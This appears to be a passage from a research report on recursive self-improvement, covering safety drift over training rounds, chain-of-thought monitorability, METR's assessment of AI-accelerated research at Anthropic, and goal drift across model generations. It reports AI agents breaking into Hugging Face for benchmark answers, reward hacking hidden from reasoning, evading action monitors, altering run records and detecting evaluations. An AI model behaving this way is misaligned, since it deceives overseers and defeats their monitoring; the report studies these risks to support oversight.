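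To preserve safety, developers probably have to train and test for it directly. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a system that does this in rounds. In each round, it produces several candidate updates, rejects any that fall below set minimums for following instructions or helping with harmless requests, and adopts the remaining one with the largest safety gain. The minimums are relative to the initial model, which is a sensible precaution. If each version could be one point worse than the one before, a model could lose ten points in ten rounds without failing a test.

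The four models that went through ReSI adopted between one and three updates each. Pu and colleagues also describe SIGMA, in which a model trains on tasks drawn from a written specification of good behaviour and judges its own answers. Safety improved and general ability did not decline, but these results cover only one round. Because ReSI and SIGMA both trained specifically for safety, it remains uncertain whether regular safety sessions would protect a model trained mostly for other purposes, especially over dozens of rounds.

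In the meantime, developers can at least do what Shao and colleagues did and run a fixed safety test every few steps, saving a complete backup each time. This would catch a sudden failure early and make it easy to undo. A gradual decline in safety is harder to undo because there may be no single bad update to remove. Each older backup is a little safer but a little less capable, so someone has to decide how much capability to give up.

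## How far people can read what a changed model is thinking

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and this text is the most direct evidence people have of why a model did something. It is especially valuable in a loop that changes weights, because nobody can read the change itself. Suppose a model that helps train its successor proposes dropping every training example shorter than 50 words. It may have reasoned that short examples are often low quality, or that refusals of harmful requests are often short and a successor that refuses less will score higher for helpfulness. The code would be the same in both cases, so a reviewer would need to read the reasoning to know which motive was behind it.

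After an update, people can give the new model ordinary tasks and read its reasoning for plans its predecessor never wrote down, such as ways to cheat on a test. This can reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for. But the update also changes the weights that produce the reasoning, so it can make a model harder to read at the same time as it introduces a bad habit.

### Why models write their reasoning down

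*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a model might write out its thinking. On hard tasks, it may be unable to finish without doing so. On easier ones, it may do so only out of habit.

The need to write comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late result in an early layer, the model has to write it down as a token and read it back in. If a model has $L$ layers and writes $n$ tokens of reasoning before it answers, its longest chain of consecutive steps is roughly

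$$L\,(n + 1)$$

where a step is the work of one layer. A model with 100 layers gets 100 steps if it answers at once, and about 100,000 if it first writes 1,000 tokens. People can usually follow what it writes because it learned language from human text. However, Korbak and colleagues stress that only some of the reasoning has to appear, and the incriminating part might not.

Models' habit of writing out their thoughts has also helped people monitor them. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written "Let's hack" before doing so. Developers therefore run monitors, usually other AI models, that read an agent's reasoning, its actions or both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found that monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

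Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test. The nonprofit evaluator METR relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought in its investigation, but there was far too much material to read by hand. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher who concluded that people can't realistically monitor so much activity without using more AI.

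### How much models now do without writing

AISI tests how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. It rates each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes. Models AISI had tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes.

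The exact figure is uncertain. When OpenAI released Astra in September, AISI cautioned that its estimate at the time might be too high, because some of the problems may have been in the model's training data. Times measured on maths problems may also not apply to other work. But a person could think of a biased rule for filtering data in well under 40 minutes, so a model may already be able to come up with some harmful proposals without planning them in writing.

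AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In a similar test in OpenAI's safety report on Astra, the model followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time in chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Both tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it unprompted.

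Monitors that see only actions have become less dependable too. In AISI's simulations, recent models evaded these monitors more often than earlier models did, although the monitors still caught nearly every attempt that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring remains useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind these results, that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had expected.

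The decline appears at more than one company. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

Models may also write differently when they expect a reader. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less once they knew about a monitor. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. People learned this by reading its reasoning, and a model that had the same suspicions but did not write them down would look more trustworthy.

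OpenAI has reported agents that tried to alter the records of their own runs. But according to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning stayed transparent in these cases, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with that reasoning.

### Better pretraining means less writing

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds real text less surprising:

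$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token $x_i$ given the tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without writing out their steps. They concluded that scaling models up will make them harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The forum user draganover (2026) collected more evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asked every leading laboratory to publish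 its own figures.

This matters for RSI because lower perplexity is an obvious target for an AI that runs pretraining experiments, and each success would tend to leave less of the successor's reasoning in the text it writes. The model would become less readable without anyone having chosen that, and no single experiment would look like the cause.

### Training that changes what models write

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of its thinking by rewarding reasoning that looks good. The model may learn to write better-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Google tested this by analysing a small training run, separate from its products, in which the process that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. They concern reward hacking, in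 which a model gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the task.

The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. Signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent in relative terms, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the reward process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

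Keeping reasoning out of the reward isn't enough, however. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to please people can affect the reasoning too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) adds that agents now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

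A self-improvement loop also adds pressure through selection. Suppose a loop produces 100 candidate successors, of which 10 cheat on tests and 8 of those 10 say so in their reasoning. A monitor rejects those 8. Cheating falls from 10 per cent of the candidates to about 2 per cent, but the remaining cheats don't reveal it in their reasoning. If the next generation descends from one of them, the monitor will catch less cheating, even though no model has tried to deceive anyone. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar effect across ordinary training runs, when developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks.

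Earlier results were more reassuring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and earns rewards, did little harm to monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were poor at controlling their written reasoning and got worse at it with more post-training. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase this control. A self-training loop uses both, so it may add to the drift in safety already seen in such loops. The findings reversed in eight months while people were still directing the research, so if a loop produced a new model every few weeks, these measurements would need to be repeated for each one.

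### Designs that reason in numbers

Some designs let a model reason without writing out its steps. In one, the model feeds its internal state, a long list of numbers, back into itself in place of a word. In another, often called recurrent depth, it runs each token through the same layers several times. If a model with $L$ layers makes $R$ passes, it gets $L \times R$ steps before it has to write anything. A model with 100 layers gets 200 steps from 2 passes, much like a somewhat deeper model. With 100 passes it gets 10,000 steps, which might be enough for a good deal of planning.

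Astra became the subject of a public argument about such designs. Mills describes a news report that a new technique had improved the model's performance but might have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputed the report. It said that Astra does write out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintended, and it attributes most of the decline to greater capability. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

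Outsiders can't easily check this explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish the full design. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture improve unwritten reasoning, so capability and design may both have contributed. It matters which contributed more, because a company can avoid a particular design much more easily than it can stop improving its models.

### Reading the internal activity instead

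If models write less, people could try to read their internal activity directly. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour, but a complete account has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had moved towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

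Researchers are having more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. One method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the activity at one layer affect what the model later produces. Averaging these measurements over many places in a text gives a way to translate the layer's activity into words. If someone asks a model which language people speak in the country whose capital is Lisbon, a good lens might show "Portugal" partway through, before the model answers.

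The average includes some very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. In their preliminary results, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

Such a tool would give a reviewer of the data-filtering proposal less information than a written argument would. A lens might show "refusal", "short" and "score", but those words fit both a model planning to remove refusals and a model worried about losing them. Researchers can check a lens on questions like the one about Lisbon, where they know the intermediate step, but they need it most when they don't know what the model is thinking and so can't check it that way. Engineers also have to fit the lens to a particular model, so they would have to refit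 and retest it as a loop changes the model's weights.

These tools are still worth having because they might reveal a motive the model never writes down. For now, they can supplement reading the model's written reasoning but can't replace it.

### Barring designs that people cannot read

People could therefore forbid a self-improving system from adopting a design whose reasoning they can't read. Korbak and colleagues more mildly suggest that developers might weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting a new architecture, record the decision, and, if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, return to an earlier version. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues more broadly that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

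The case for a firm rule limiting hidden reasoning is stronger under RSI than in ordinary development. A human researcher who finds that hidden reasoning improves a benchmark score may hold back because colleagues would object. An automated search for better designs has no such check unless somebody builds one in. The change would also be hard to reverse, because later rounds would build on it and returning to written reasoning would mean giving up their gains. The rule would be fairly easy to enforce inside a company, because engineers can work out from a design, before any training, how many steps a model can take between one written token and the next, and cap that number.

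A cap on depth would not be enough, though. If OpenAI is right that most of Astra's loss of monitorability came from greater capability, the cap would have done little to prevent it. The rule would also need a limit that each successor is tested against, such as how hard a problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning. Like ReSI's safety minimums, this limit should stay fixed from the start, so that small losses can't add up over many rounds. In its report on Astra, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no number.

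Such a limit would reduce performance. OpenAI's evaluations suggest that using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer could make up some of the loss. The smaller model can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it takes more computing power. If the readable model needed twice as much computing power per task, an AI-run laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could do only half as much work. Slower self-improvement is partly a benefit for an overseer, but a company with a less careful rival would see it only as a loss. The performance lost by giving up recurrent designs is harder to estimate, since it depends on how good they become.

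Critics can object that the rule would protect a record that may be false. Written reasoning is incomplete even when nothing has gone wrong, and the Google experiment shows that a model can keep hacking while mentioning it less. A model could propose a change meant to weaken a safety test and write out all the ordinary engineering without stating that purpose. Reviewers who saw pages of sensible notes might trust the proposal more than if they had seen no notes at all.

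This is a good reason not to treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of safety, and Korbak and colleagues warn against a false sense of security, but it is a weaker reason to abandon the rule. Incomplete evidence still catches some misbehaviour, and a model has less room to mislead when it has to write out its reasoning to complete a task. In OpenAI's tests, Astra showed no sign of being able to hide reasoning it needed for a hard task inside unrelated text. But this protection covers fewer tasks as models do more without writing out their reasoning, so the rule is most useful if people adopt it early.

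Korbak and colleagues raise a different worry, that promising to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. Training a model's reasoning directly might make the model safer, even if it made the reasoning somewhat less informative. A sensible rule could allow such training as an exception when people outside the loop have approved it, but should not let the system grant itself the exception.

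The rule would affect some forms of self-improvement much more than others. An agent that edits only its scaffold keeps the same model, so its overseers have no new weights or architecture to check. They would still have to watch for prompt edits that make the model write less, such as an instruction to be brief. A loop that retrains a fixed design needs a new readability test every round, and one that may also redesign the model needs the cap on depth as well.

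A company could lower the cost by applying the rule only to models that take part in AI research and selling less readable models for other work. It would then have to keep the less readable models out of AI research, even if one of them was the best at that research.

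## AI systems that do the research behind their successors

AI companies already use their current models for much of the research and engineering behind the next ones. The current model works alongside people and doesn't edit its own code or weights. Each round ends with a newly trained model that takes over the work. Of the forms of self-improvement that could become full RSI, this one is closest to what the leading companies do now.

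### From a goal to a new model

Suppose a company wants its next model to work reliably on tasks that take several days. One round might go as follows:

1. People choose the goal and decide how much computing power to spend on it.
2. AI agents suggest changes to the training data or method, write the code, and try the changes on small models.
3. People and agents study the results. People decide which results to trust and which changes to combine.
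4. People approve the full training run, and agents help to keep it going.
5. The company tests the new model. If staff approve it for internal use, it runs the agents in the next round.

Agents already do some of the work in step 4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

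In the formal account, the new model is the policy $h$ and the training recipe is part of the learning rules $B$. The updater $U$ is the whole research operation, including the staff, their tools and the agents. A new model therefore changes the policy and the updater together, so earlier checks on both are out of date.

### How much of the work AI does

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In its October securities filing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

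The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

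Claude is also good at running experiments toward a goal someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would not speed up this much.

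Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for its best of April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. These results support asking a model for advice when research is going badly, but not letting it make every decision.

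Anthropic later estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to the Associated Press' *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI's figures are less detailed. In September 2026, it announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined work, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, this one must have started at 1 per cent or less.

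Outside researchers disagree about how new this is. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next. He said that attempts to have models train and improve new systems have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

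### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these figures come from the companies themselves and mostly measure activity. Finding out whether AI is speeding up progress requires measuring how quickly the models improve, including unreleased ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to do this so far.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse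 individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. A ratio of 1.9 between the later and earlier rates would mean, for example, that scores that had been rising by 10 points a year now rise by 19.

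| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The overall judgment compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and the team was not unanimous. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa explains, the wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

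METR offers two possible explanations of why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and the published evidence doesn't settle which is right.

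Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data on public models alone could be read as a single jump when Mythos appeared in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent unreleased models makes the faster pace look lasting and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found a doubling because they were looking for one.

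The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's capability update from later in November, warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where a removal mattered. Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint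 that readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter most for predicting whether Anthropic's progress will continue. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding back that progress. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the uncertain benchmark trend, but they can't check the reasons for expecting it to continue.

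In METR's account, too, people still have a large role. Chan and Huamani report that METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast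 at their own work.

That figure is compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on better methods, which make the same computing power go further. Suppose each normally contributes half of the growth, and the growth in computing power doesn't speed up. To double the total, progress on methods has to become three times as fast:

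$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = 2$$

Better methods also require experiments, which need computing power as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' output. To triple that progress with the same computing power, researchers would need to produce nine times as much. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that they would need to produce 4 to 9 times as much. She then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. This is close to the staff's figure, but METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

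METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour, by people or AI, and $C$ is computing power for experiments. If $C$ stays the same, $L$ has to rise about 3.5-fold to double progress. If $C$ doubles too, $L$ only has to double. Tadepalli argues that a company with much more productive researchers would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

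The split depends partly on how causes are counted. If Anthropic bought more computing power only because AI gave its researchers more to test, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But Tadepalli's argument matters for oversight, because if experiments need computing power in proportion to the ideas people and agents produce, a limit on research computing would slow the loop considerably, even with very capable agents.

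### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches this threshold only if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

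METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence on this subject before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that Anthropic's argument had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

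Brinsa compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

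The company's position then changed within days. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. The next day Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met it, but called the assessment uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

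Anthropic now accepts that it has met the threshold, and the remaining dispute is about when it did. The available measurements probably can't settle that date. The threshold is a ratio of 2, and METR's main analysis can't distinguish 1.5 from 2.8. METR also compared recent progress with progress in the period from March 2024, which may not include the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI helped much. If progress in that period was unusually slow, the ratio is too high.

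With this much uncertainty, a company can honestly report a best estimate just under 2 for months after the true figure has passed 2. An early warning would work better if it required action once a doubling became plausible. Under that rule, Anthropic's private report would have triggered the warning in August.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In one, progress stalls because research judgment doesn't come from larger models or because chips and electricity run short. This would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, since none of the capabilities it can measure has begun to level off.

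Anthropic thinks it more likely that AI will automate most of the development process while people continue to set directions and judge results. The steps that haven't sped up then limit the overall pace, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose agents do 90 per cent of a project's work 50 times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then goes about 8.5 times as fast, and the people's part takes up 85 per cent of the remaining time. Better agents would now speed it up very little. The only way left for a manager to make it much faster is to remove people from the steps they still do, which are the steps oversight depends on.

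In the remaining scenario, AI systems design and train their own successors. Available computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would determine the pace of progress, and people would mostly check the work of a laboratory run by AI. Anthropic says it has no good intuitions about what such a world would look like.

Competition could push companies towards this outcome even if they have doubts about it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, describes "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

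### Training runs as points of control

An edit to an agent's prompt can take effect immediately, whereas a newly trained model does nothing until someone runs it. The company that trained it can keep it on isolated machines, test it for weeks alongside its predecessor, and, if the results are bad, delete it and go back to the old model. A large training run is also hard to start by accident. Pretraining a leading model plausibly costs a billion dollars, according to Piper, so the people who control budgets and chips can refuse to go ahead.

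These tests protect the loop only if they take place before the company's own researchers start using the model. Testing just before public release is too late, because by then the model may have spent months working on its successor. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. A regulator who followed only product launches would miss these dates and so would not know when the next round of research began.

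Important changes also happen between large training runs, when staff and agents revise data filters, grading programs and the tools that agents use, and retrain existing models on a smaller scale. Each change may look too minor to need a formal decision, yet together they determine much of what the next large run produces. An overseer could require the company to freeze the training recipe some weeks before each large run and review it as a whole. This would work only if reviewers could understand the recipe in that time.

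### When people can't review the work

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code. If an engineer spends one day a week reviewing colleagues' code and they start producing eight times as much, reviewing it all with the same care would take eight days a week. The engineer would have to read faster, read only a sample, or leave some of the reviewing to AI.

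An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. In Anthropic's test on past changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful. But it would have missed the rest, and the test covered accidental bugs, not faults that the author had reason to hide. When Claude also wrote the code, the author and reviewer may share blind spots.

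People have even more trouble reviewing the research itself. Anthropic's employees now have more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Piper expects that people will eventually read AI-written reports on experiments that AI designed and ran, with each new report arriving before they have finished the last. To check the agents' work, people would then depend on the agents' own account of it. Something similar already happens on a small scale. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

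People could focus on the few decisions with the widest effects, such as what the training rewards and which data it uses. This is sensible if they can identify those decisions. A one-line change to a data filter may matter more than a thousand lines of new interface code, and someone who relies on an agent's summary may never learn of the filter change.

### Passing goals from one model to the next

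One flawed model can influence all its successors. For example, a model that puts slightly too much weight on passing tests might write grading programs for its successor's training that give full marks to some solutions that pass the tests without solving the problem. The successor would learn to put even more weight on passing tests, and would then write the next set of graders. This could happen without anyone intending it or any model deceiving anyone. The flaw can also pass through training data that looks harmless, as in the experiment where a student model trained on lists of numbers from its teacher picked up the teacher's preference for owls.

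Anthropic raises the same concern that the misalignment occasionally seen in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control.

A simple calculation shows how a small risk adds up. Suppose each generation has a probability of 0.99 of keeping the goals people intended, provided that the generation before it kept them. Suppose also that a generation which loses them never gets them back. The probability that the goals survive fifty generations is

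$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

So a process that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has about a 39 per cent chance of failing somewhere along the way. Now suppose that tests catch nine failures in ten, and that the company discards each model that fails them and trains a replacement. The chance of an unnoticed failure falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000 per generation, which gives

$$0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$$

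Good tests therefore help a great deal, even though they are far from perfect. But the calculation assumes that each generation has the same chance of failing, and that the tests have the same chance of catching a failure, whatever happened in earlier generations. Real generations share much of their data, code and staff, and often the same tests. The tests may also get worse as models become more capable and better at recognising them. If the tests caught nine in ten failures for the first twenty-five generations but only half after that, the probability of keeping the goals would be about 0.86.

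The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a failure nobody notices immediately is permanent, when a later test might find it. If every test had a separate nine-in-ten chance of catching an inherited fault, only one fault in a hundred would get past two generations of tests. But if the company ran the same test each time, it would probably keep missing the same faults. So a company should vary its tests between generations and have different people design them. It should also keep old models so that it can return to one when a new test finds an old fault.

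Goals can also change gradually, which the calculation doesn't account for. To catch this, a company could compare each new model with a fixed early version, as ReSI does with its safety minimums.

### Could well-aligned models improve their successors?

The opposing view is that a good model would make successors better than itself, rather than slightly worse copies. Anthropic suggests that sufficiently aligned and capable models might find alignment solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they couldn't. Models can already do some research of this kind, as Anthropic found when it gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

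This would change the long-run result. Suppose the first generation has a 1 per cent chance of losing the intended goals, and each sound generation reduces the chance for the next by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on. The chances over all future generations add up to only

$$0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + \dots = 0.1$$

The probability of keeping the goals then never falls below about 0.90, however many generations follow. With a constant 1 per cent risk per generation, it approaches zero. The outcome therefore depends on whether each generation makes the next one safer, and by how much.

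There are reasons to doubt that this will happen by itself. People can rely on the first model's help only if it is already trustworthy, and Good's hope for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it has the same difficulty. AI also speeds up research most where a program can grade the results, such as a model's speed or its score on a coding test. Grading whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested is much harder, so the same agents might improve capability much faster than alignment. A model with a subtle flaw could also produce convincing alignment research that leaves the flaw in place.

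Early checks are just as important even if the hopeful view is right, because about half the risk in the example above falls in the first seven generations. A company that expects its models to make each other safer should therefore be most careful with the first ones it allows to do this research, while its staff can still follow much of the work.

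## Who decides whether a change counts as an improvement

An AI system can propose changes to itself without knowing what its developers want. The developers' intentions affect the outcome mainly through the acceptance test, which determines which changes the successor keeps. If the test measures only speed, the successor will keep a change that makes it faster by skipping a safety check.

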